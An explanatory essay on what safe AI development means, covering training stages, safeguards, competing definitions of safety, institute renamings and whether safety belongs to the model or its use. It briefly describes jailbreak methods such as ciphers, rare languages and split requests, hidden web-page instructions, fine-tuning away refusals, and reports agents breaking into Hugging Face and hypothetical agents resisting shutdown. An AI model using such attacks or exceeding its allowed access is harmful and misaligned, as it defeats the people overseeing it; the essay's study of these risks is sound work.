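# What safe AI development means in practice, and when safety work should happen

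## How is an AI system made, and where can safety work enter?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer. Companies build it with deep learning, in which a training program runs through a vast number of examples and adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") in a large network of simple processing units, so programmers don't have to write the rules by hand. "Safe AI development" usually means the effort to keep such software from causing serious harm. Most people in the field support this effort but disagree about what it requires and when it should happen. The disagreement about timing is hard to follow without knowing how the software is made, because some things a developer can do in the first month of a project are no longer possible by the last.

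The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, divides AI development into data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates. It adds that the stages overlap and that different companies sometimes carry out different ones. Developers test throughout, and they can use a model internally before anyone outside sees it.

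One danger can serve as an example at every stage: a model could help someone make a pathogen, a microbe that causes disease. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. This would be misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm intentionally. An accident is harm that no user wanted, such as a legal brief full of invented precedents, or an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) breaking into a computer that nobody told it to access. Making a model better at doing what its user wants should reduce accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to someone with bad intentions.

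### Training the model

Developers and the data workers they hire start by collecting training data, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and private information, and filter out text they consider harmful. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, on data that included public web text, public and private datasets, and text written by other models, according to its Transparency Hub (2026).

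This is the easiest stage at which to keep material out of what a model learns. Training on virology papers may make a model more useful to somebody with a harmful biology project, so the developer can leave the papers out. Bengio and colleagues judge that such filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it can make a model harder to turn to harmful use later. But filters make mistakes on datasets this large, especially when the text is in many languages, and the same paper may help both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons project. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from pasting in the missing paper, or a product with web access from fetching it.

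Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, turns the data into a "base model". It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer's engineers run it, sometimes on another company's machines, and can stop the run or change what goes into it. If the developer discovers after the run that the data included papers that should have been filtered out, it must either train the model further to counteract them or pay for another run.

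A base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled policy about what to help with, so developers give it one in post-training. Staff and paid annotators write examples of good answers or rate the model's own answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, to make the model produce highly rated kinds of answers more often. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

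Much of the work on alignment happens at this stage. Alignment means making a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers or users intend. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests, which is one kind of safeguard, a measure that limits harm from a model. Alignment and safeguards overlap, but a model aligned only with its user's wishes would explain how to make a pathogen if asked, while refusals are meant to limit harm whoever is asking.

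Refusals carry over into every product built on the model. But the knowledge remains in the model, and people find wordings that get it out. These "jailbreaks" include writing the request in cipher, asking in a language that was scarce in the training data, and splitting the task into questions that each look innocent. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct such attacks and train the model to resist them, and attackers then look for new ones. Some requests are also ambiguous. A student, a civil servant and a terrorist might all use the same words to ask about weak points in a country's defences against biological attack.

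### From model to system

All this training produces an AI model, which is the trained network itself. People use AI systems, which combine a model with its instructions, tools, filters, users and setting. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat window and adds web access and connections to other applications. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced two systems that share the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Claude Fable 5 was for general access and had additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

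Filtering requests is work on the system. A separate program checks what the user types and what the model writes back, and can block either. Anthropic uses these filters on Claude Sonnet 5.5 to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer can revise a filter without retraining the model, and a user who has talked the model out of a refusal still has to get past the filter. But filters need extra computing power, some attacks get past them, and strict ones hinder legitimate science. For the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose broader safeguards that also limit biology research with both good and harmful uses.

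Filters also work only where somebody has installed them. Outside companies often build their own products on a model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that much of the protection in a developer's own app may be missing from these products. Responsibility then falls on the outside company. The researchers found little or no published research on how widely or how well such companies add their own protections.

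### Testing and internal use

A safety evaluation tests what harm a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. One form is red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, for instance by searching for prompts that produce forbidden answers. Developers now use other models as attackers too. Company staff and outsiders both run these tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside testers of that model, released in September 2026, included the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular.

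Testing informs the next decision, which may be more training, stronger safeguards, a narrower release or no release, but it doesn't change the model itself. Some developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Anthropic's similar "CB-1" threshold applies if a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons.

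For example, OpenAI tested Astra on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Astra scored 55.78%, while 36 expert virologists had averaged 22.1%. Another test had 60 questions on know-how that people mostly pick up at the laboratory bench, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused or sidestepped many of the questions. OpenAI then counted those as correct to get an upper bound, which was 90%. Refusals can hide the ability being tested, so testers need to check whether they explain a low score. Astra passed the indicative mark on three of the four tests for this threshold, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

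By this time the company may already have deployed the model internally, meaning that its own staff and systems use it before public release or without one. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about internal deployment. The developer still has every option, including retraining the model or switching it off. In the pathogen case, the concern is an insider with privileged access or a thief who copies the weights, since neither has to go through the public product's filters.

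OpenAI describes controls for Astra at this stage that address both. The company encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it broadly, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. The immediate reason was cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI therefore treats malicious users and unauthorised acts by the model as separate sources of harm, which matches the earlier distinction between misuse and accident.

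### Release and after

Release makes a model available outside the company that built it, and the developer's main choice is who can use which functions. It can vet users, reserve the strongest functions for approved people and ban those who break the rules. With Astra, OpenAI planned to let a group of testers do advanced cybersecurity work before other users could. In biology, the same arrangement could let a vaccine laboratory get answers to questions that the public product refuses. A filter or a trained refusal cannot easily make that exception, because the laboratory and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words. Restricting access cannot guarantee that an approved person stays honest, though. Attackers can also steal a trusted account, and a banned user can try to open another.

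In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and can't recall them afterwards. Account limits, filters and monitoring don't apply to downloaded copies, because they work only on the developer's own servers. Users can also remove trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Leaving material out of the original training data is the protection most likely to last. Some specialised biology tools have no safeguards to begin with. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any.

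If the model stays on the developer's servers, the work continues as staff collect feedback, adjust filters, connect the model to newer information and fine-tune it to fix problems that appear in real use. They can also watch for patterns of misuse that a check on a single request would miss. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a pathogen would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting help over many steps, so it is less concerned about one bad answer getting past one layer of defence. In its general products, it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make misuse harder. Monitoring can link suspicious questions and lead to a ban, but it can't take back an answer the user has already read, and it covers only traffic the company can see.

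It also leaves most of the evidence with the company. According to Strauss and colleagues, independent researchers mostly cannot get user logs, incident reports or internal test results, which makes a developer's safety claims hard to check from outside. Other obstacles to a would-be attacker do not depend on the developer. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders.

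No single measure covers the whole path from a training set to a finished weapon, so developers combine several. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. Companies then use what they learn from monitoring one model to develop the next. For example, OpenAI built some of its hardest tests for Astra around real conversations that its existing models had not handled well.

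### Two senses of "when"

Because of that loop, people arguing about whether safety work should come early can easily misunderstand each other. "Early" may refer to a stage in making one system, as when someone prefers cleaning the data before pretraining to adding a filter at the end. It may also refer to a date in the history of the technology, as when people debate whether to start now, while no model can do the damage, or wait until such models are near and researchers can study systems similar to them.

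Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of timing in the historical sense. Policymakers who act too early may introduce measures that fail or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave societies vulnerable. Either choice is compatible with any view about which stage of development safety work should focus on.

Suppose no model can yet give useful help with a pathogen, and two researchers, Ruth and Omar, are arguing about next year's budget. Ruth wants money now for account checks and misuse monitoring, which apply late in the process, once people are using the model. She wants to start early because training staff and agreeing rules with laboratories will take years. She opposes filtering the training data because she thinks it would harm medicine too much. Omar would start later but intervene at an earlier stage. He thinks research done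 today would study the wrong models, so he would rather wait until models are close to giving dangerous help. He would then remove virology papers from the training data before pretraining begins, because a filter on the company's servers is no help if someone steals the weights.

An experiment showing that data filtering works with little harm to medicine would count against Ruth's choice of stage. But it would not weaken her case for starting now, and might strengthen it, because someone would have to run the experiment before anyone trained the dangerous model.

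## What does it mean to call an AI system safe?

Ruth and Omar disagree about timing, but they would both call a model unsafe if it helped a novice make a pathogen. Researchers would not all call each of the following three imagined systems unsafe, although each harms someone. A bank trains a model on years of biased loan decisions, and the model turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than similar applicants from another. A man with depression talks to a chatbot every night for months, and it keeps agreeing with his bleakest thoughts until he needs hospital treatment. An AI agent working on a programming task breaks into another company's computers to copy a file, although nobody asked it to.

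### Freedom from unacceptable risk

The oldest of the competing definitions comes from safety science, which studies how to prevent accidents in engineered systems such as aircraft and power stations. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adapts it to AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers can rarely remove a risk completely (any car that is driven could hurt someone), so a system is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable. This leaves open who should judge what is acceptable. Habli includes the word "use" because safety depends on the setting. A program that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog is dangerous in a driverless car but harmless if it only sorts holiday photographs. This raises the question of whether a model on its own can be safe at all.

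Much then depends on what counts as harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the traditional answer as damage to human health, property or the environment, where damage to health covers death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. A system can do other bad things, such as treating people unfairly, and still be safe in this sense. Fearnley and Habli start from this definition partly because engineers already use it. International standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, are based on the same idea, and companies often use compliance with them as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

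*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft by a larger group at the University of York, gives other reasons why engineers concentrated on physical harm. Physical harm is easy to observe and measure, and hardly anyone disputes that it is bad, so regulators could act on it without taking a political side. Older systems also had fewer ways to cause other kinds of harm. The control software in a 1970s power station, for example, couldn't form relationships with the workers, though it could injure them if it failed.

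### Accidents, catastrophes and bad answers

Machine-learning researchers often sort problems by their cause instead. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research programme from 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for clean floors. This definition covers any kind of harm, so it can include the bank's model if nobody meant it to discriminate. It fits less well when a model gives a terrorist exactly the help he asked for. Lin, Sun and Shroff write in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) that Amodei and colleagues treated protection against malicious people as a separate but closely related field.

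Other researchers use "AI safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophes that future systems might cause, including human extinction. They expect companies to build agents that pursue long-term goals without supervision. They argue that such an agent would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. If an agent more capable than people had a goal that conflicted with human interests, people might be unable to correct it. These researchers give such a disaster priority because, unlike after an ordinary accident, engineers might have no chance to learn from it and try again.

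For people who moderate chatbots or write content policies, a safe system is often one that doesn't produce harmful output. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) describes a moderation method based on what might happen if a model complied with a request. The harmful effects it lists include death, injury, lasting distress, brief anger or sadness, and loss of reputation. Checking outputs is practical because a developer can run the same test on thousands of answers. But it is less useful for harm that builds up slowly, since each message to the depressed man might look kind on its own. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that existing safety frameworks treat emotional harms narrowly or not at all, and they call for new ones that account for cumulative effects.

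### How the word grew

Fearnley and Habli think this variety is an example of "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way ideas about harm expand over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to adults at work and to messages online. Haslam calls this spread to new kinds of behaviour or new settings "horizontal creep". People also began to use the word for milder acts, such as ones that happened only once or without intent, which he calls "vertical creep".

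According to Fearnley and Habli, the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded in two directions. It has expanded horizontally to cover more kinds of harm, including discrimination, damage to democracy, and human extinction. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in 2023, listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the matters relevant to safety. The term has also expanded vertically to cover less severe harms, such as anxiety and addictive use, as well as trauma. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change partly to the technology, since a chatbot can adapt what it writes to one person's weaknesses and do so for many people at once. A conversation that wouldn't bother most users may also seriously harm someone who is already ill, and concern for such users lowers the threshold for what counts as a safety problem.

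The researchers see benefits in using "safety" more broadly. Developers who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how one leads to another. The broader term also pushes people to specify which harms they mean. That could improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer would have to write down, for example, whether it had considered depression or misinformation, and for whom it had reduced the risk.

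The drawbacks of expanding the meaning of "safety" include quarrels within the field and vagueness. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Confusion about the term can also help companies practise "safetywashing", presenting a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety. Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether the expansion is good or bad overall.

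Their evidence is mostly quotations from governments, research institutes and academics, which show that people use the word in all these ways but don't measure how usage changed over time. The account also depends on its starting point. Extinction is a recent addition compared with engineering standards. But Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reports that for most of the previous decade the people who talked about "AI safety" were a small group worried about catastrophe. By that account, extinction was the original subject and unfair loans came later. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that the foundational research had always been broad and that the UK institute had tried to narrow it.

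### The case for counting every harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work to reduce bias, invasions of privacy and bioterrorism. It excludes work with other aims, such as finding ways for AI to improve political representation or asking whether those who use AI have legitimate power over others.

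The two philosophers think many researchers already profess something like this but don't apply it. They distinguish the "manifest" concept, which is the definition people believe they follow, from the "operative" concept, which determines their actual judgements. A researcher might say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, and then tell a colleague who studies biased loan models that her work is ethics, not safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely largely on definitions and mission statements to show the mismatch. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, began with a broad definition and then emphasized existential risk. These texts are inconsistent, but they still only show what people say about their field. Records of which papers conferences rejected, or which projects funders turned down, would be better evidence of the concept researchers apply.

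The first argument for the broad concept is that it explains why very different projects belong together. Some philosophers ask whether an intelligent agent would seek power, while some engineers write programs that detect unusual inputs, but both aim to prevent harm. A definition limited to future catastrophes would fit much of the field's central work badly, because researchers use the same methods to resist jailbreaks or understand a model's inner workings whether the harm is large or small. Large and small harms may also have the same cause, as when a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training text.

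Their second argument is practical. They imagine one research community that chooses projects by how much harm each would prevent, another that considers only catastrophes, and a third that accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because it never has to reject a good project for being the wrong type. They point out that if two teams ran similar experiments on today's models, a community devoted to catastrophe would welcome only the team that tied its results to future models. Under their proposal, work on catastrophes would compete with everything else for money and attention, and they suspect it would not win. They also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

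This practical argument is the weaker of the two. If the safety community studied only catastrophes, researchers who work on bias would still have their own conferences and might prevent just as much harm there. The argument also depends on people being able to compare how much harm a project on fair lending and one on human extinction would prevent. People disagree about that comparison, so merging the fields might only move the dispute to grant committees. A definition of a research field also can't settle whether a particular system is safe. Nearly every useful system causes some harm, so a developer would still need the engineers' idea of acceptable risk.

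### Separate names, or a line in the middle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with it are different projects and should have different names. He said it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also guessed that some bias researchers were broadening the term "safety" to undermine work on preventing extinction. Albergotti offers no evidence of this, but the case for separate names doesn't depend on it.

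Albergotti makes a related point about institutions. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and nobody expects it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He thinks the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of computer-generated pictures. If one office did both, a political fight about the pictures could reduce support for its work on weapons.

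That is a good reason to have separate teams, but it doesn't show that the teams belong to separate fields. A hospital's heart surgeons don't treat depression, but heart surgery and psychiatry are both branches of medicine, and the two departments can share records.

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues take a position between the two. They would add psychological harm to the traditional list but leave out "systemic" harm, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy. They argue that safety engineers couldn't assess systemic harm with their existing methods, because it develops over a long time, depends on politics and culture as well as software, and may not be visible in a model's outputs. Psychologists, however, already have tools for assessing distress.

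The group uses a "bow-tie" diagram, an existing technique for mapping a risk, to illustrate how engineers might include psychological harm. An abusive message from a chatbot goes in the middle. Its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, along with measures that could prevent the message, such as more adversarial testing. Its consequences for the user go on the right, along with measures that could limit them, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot.

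The York researchers define psychological harm broadly enough to include passing frustration as well as mental illness. A chatbot that frustrates users would not necessarily be unsafe, because the risk would still have to be unacceptable. The researchers assign discrimination and other social harms to "ethical AI", a wider category that contains safe AI, so a system could be safe and still be unethical to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, also includes psychological harm, describing the hazards that concern the safety profession as physical, environmental and "increasingly some psychological harm".

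But some social harms are easier to measure than psychological ones. An auditor could send the bank's model pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting ethnicity, such as a name, and count the refusals. Finding out whether a chatbot worsened someone's depression could take months, and the illness might have got worse anyway. The York group's argument about methods is therefore a good reason to leave out the erosion of democracy, but not a biased loan decision. Habli, who also worked on the draft, had written a year earlier that AI safety should consider harms ranging from social bias to physical accidents.

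### The loan, the chatbot and the break-in

The definitions lead to different verdicts on the three cases.

| What makes a system unsafe | Biased loan model | Chatbot that worsens a mental illness | Agent that breaks into another company's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment | No. An unfair refusal damages none of these. | Unclear. Severe psychological injury counts, but a worsened illness may not. | Yes, if it damages equipment or endangers people. Copying a file is a harder case. |
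| Unacceptable risk of physical or psychological harm (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues) | Not because of the discrimination, though an applicant's distress could count. | Yes. | Yes, if damage or distress is likely to follow. |
| Unintended harm from poor design | Yes, if nobody meant to discriminate. | Yes, if nobody meant to harm the user. | Yes, since nobody told it to break in. |
| Possible catastrophe from future systems | No. | No. | Not yet, but it may be a warning about more capable agents. |
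| Any harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Yes. Preventing it is safety research. | Yes, for the same reason. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Harmful output | Probably not. The output is only a score or a refusal. | Not if moderators judge each message separately. | Only if someone checks the agent's commands as well as its text. |

The chatbot's place in the first row is uncertain because Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological damage in the traditional meaning of safety, but also list worsened mental health conditions as an example of vertical creep. A man who needs hospital treatment seems to fit both.

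The agent interests the widest range of people. Someone who cares only about extinction has little reason to study the loan model but good reason to study a system that ignores limits to finish its task. OpenAI's agents did something similar at Hugging Face. People disagree most about the loan model, because its harm is real and easy to measure but doesn't physically injure anyone or threaten humanity.

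### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. In their definitions, safety concerns harm that nobody meant to cause, while security concerns deliberate attacks. They compare the difference to sending a message. If noise on the line garbles the message, the recipient can detect the error with a checksum, a number calculated from the text. But an enemy who alters the message can also calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs cryptography. Habli makes the same distinction, treating unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event.

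The agent's case involves both safety and security. If the agent broke in without any attacker's influence, its developer had a safety failure and the company it entered had a security breach. If a criminal hid instructions on a web page and the agent followed them, the developer had a security failure too. Lin and colleagues accept that one kind of failure often leads to the other. They classify the biased loan model as a safety problem and a terrorist tricking a chatbot into helping with a pathogen as a security problem, though they point out that the first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, included malicious use in safety.

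### What hangs on the word

These distinctions affect who gets funding and whose advice counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a field influence what researchers read, whom they work with and whom officials treat as experts. If a foundation defines "AI safety" narrowly when awarding grants, a researcher with a cheap test for biased lending won't qualify. A parliament taking evidence from safety experts may not invite that researcher either.

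Legal definitions of harm determine what companies have to prevent. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues cite the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as physical or psychological. They also cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which would have banned manipulative systems likely to cause either kind. But lawmakers often leave "psychological harm" undefined, so a company may not know whether a rule covers brief distress or only a breakdown. Whether a system is called "unsafe" matters less for other harms. For example, where the law forbids discrimination in lending, a bank has to comply whatever its model is called.

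In 2025 governments began to drop the word "safety". On 14 February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would study more serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Their statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier list of risks, which included bias and discrimination. Both men could still be right about the staff's past work if bias was on the list but received little attention.

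Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His research organisation had asked the government in 2023 for an "expansive" definition of AI safety. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the social effects of AI, saw the government institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science organisation as a turn towards military and national security uses.

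The word "security" is attractive partly because people think they know what it means. *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (Axios) reports that experts agreed AI security is about protecting models from hacks, data theft and tampering, but defined safety much more loosely. The British government used "security" more broadly. Ten days after the renaming, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The institute's work would therefore still cover an agent that breaks into a company without instructions, but not a biased loan model.

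The US followed on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Read strictly, "demonstrable" could exclude not only bias but also the danger that worries Yudkowsky most, because nobody can yet demonstrate a catastrophe caused by a future system.

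Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a comment welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw priorities shift away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

The institutes' international network also changed its name. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024, its mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aimed "to advance AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The new name describes the members' methods but not their purpose, which may make it easier for governments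 that disagree about which harms matter to keep sharing tests.

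## Does safety lie in the model or in how it is used?

Developers test a general-purpose model before they know who will use it or for what. Habli's definition ties safety to use, so it is unclear how much these tests can establish. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, people can't ask whether a model is safe until they have specified a setting. Critics reply that some dangers are present in any setting. The dispute affects whether safety work falls mainly to the developer before release, or mainly to "deployers" (the organisations that put a model to use in a product or service) and others who deal with its output.

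### An email the model can't judge

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email telling an office worker that a project deadline has moved and asking her to open a link. The same email could be ordinary office work or phishing, depending on whether the link leads to the new schedule or to a fake login page that steals her password. The harmful part is the web page, which the person asking for the email doesn't need to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

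They find the same problem with propaganda. A model trained never to write anything false could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did. Developers may eventually learn to prevent jailbreaks, but that would not stop this kind of misuse, because the model breaks no rules when it summarises the news or writes the office email.

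Defences against misuse should therefore be mostly outside the model, at the points where attackers use what it produces. Email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies can identify malicious accounts afterwards more easily than they can train a model to judge each request, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together, and sometimes at a real attack. They admitted there was little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

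The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say its argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell who has consented. In a footnote, they accepted the correction but still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because this inconveniences users far less than blocking all emails would. This means a developer can sensibly put a safeguard in the model even when the model lacks context, if the harm is serious and honest users lose little.

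### Reliable parts, unsafe whole

Engineers had a version of this argument long before chatbots. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson illustrates it with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during descent, which was normal for those legs. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

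Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure the reliability of a valve on a workbench, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing what kind of plant it will go into. Leveson calls safety an "emergent" property, one that belongs to a whole system and has no meaning for a part considered alone. For example, a gun may be reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable there.

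In her view, engineers may still need to change the parts, but they should first work out which states of the whole system would be dangerous, then impose constraints that keep the system out of them. For the lander, one constraint was that the engines must stay on until the craft reached the surface. A software change might have been enough to enforce this, but nobody would have known to make it by studying the software alone.

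Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies this approach to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the car's automated system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe sees two possible constraints. Engineers could improve the vision model so that it detects predictable hazards such as a crossing lorry, or the company could limit its use to situations where its mistakes aren't dangerous, which wouldn't require a better model.

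In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A very accurate face-recognition system can help a malicious government persecute a minority. An unreliable weather model can still be part of safe air travel, because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. He criticises the first *International AI Safety Report* for defining a system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, which leaves out the people using it. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, since engineers derive safety requirements from a particular use, and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

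### Three layers of assessment

If safety depends on people and institutions as well as software, testers need to examine those too. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of assessment, each adding more context. All of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which itself builds generative AI models.

The main example is misinformation. An assessment of capability measures how often a model produces false statements, and may also cover its training data or filters. An assessment of human interaction tests whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who they are and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. An assessment of systemic impact measures wider effects, such as a loss of trust in news media, which may depend on whether a country has respected fact-checkers. A model that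 does badly in the first assessment could cause little harm in a product whose users check everything. Harm could also come from a model that does well, through an effect too small to notice in any one conversation.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Some of the missing evaluations would be difficult to do. A one-hour experiment would miss harm that develops as slowly as the depressed man's did, and it is even harder to separate AI's effects on a whole society from other causes. The survey is three years old, and they did not claim it was complete, so it can't show how large the gap is now.

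### Dangers that travel with the model

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system for a specific use, such as a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns a frontier model regardless of its later use, including whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

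Upstream work is easiest to justify for abilities that are dangerous in nearly any setting. Leveson's gun is harmless in the desert because nobody else is there, but a developer that releases a model to millions of people has to assume that some will use it where it can harm others. The developer doesn't know what each user wants, but it knows that some will be criminals, which is enough context to judge some abilities. Dobbe's point about reliability doesn't answer this argument, because a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen doesn't measure reliability, and a model that did so more reliably would be more dangerous.

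Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already online, that the hard part was laboratory work, and that most questions about laboratory work concern ordinary biology. They also argued that developers would have to make a model refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist. Their point about laboratory work is less reassuring now that GPT-6 Astra has outscored expert virologists on written questions about troubleshooting experiments, although a written test doesn't show that a novice could carry out the advice. Their point about refusals has proved more accurate, since the broader safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 also limit legitimate biology research, as they predicted. Anthropic accepted this drawback, much as other developers accept the drawbacks of blocking nude images.

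Open-weight release gives developers another reason to work on the model itself. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the original product's other safeguards and can remove its trained refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. But a criminal who runs a model on his own computer is its host and won't report his own misuse. Their essay recommends judging open release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. On that basis, they thought open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in making sexual images without consent. The method still seems sound, but findings about 2024 models can't be assumed to hold for 2026 models.

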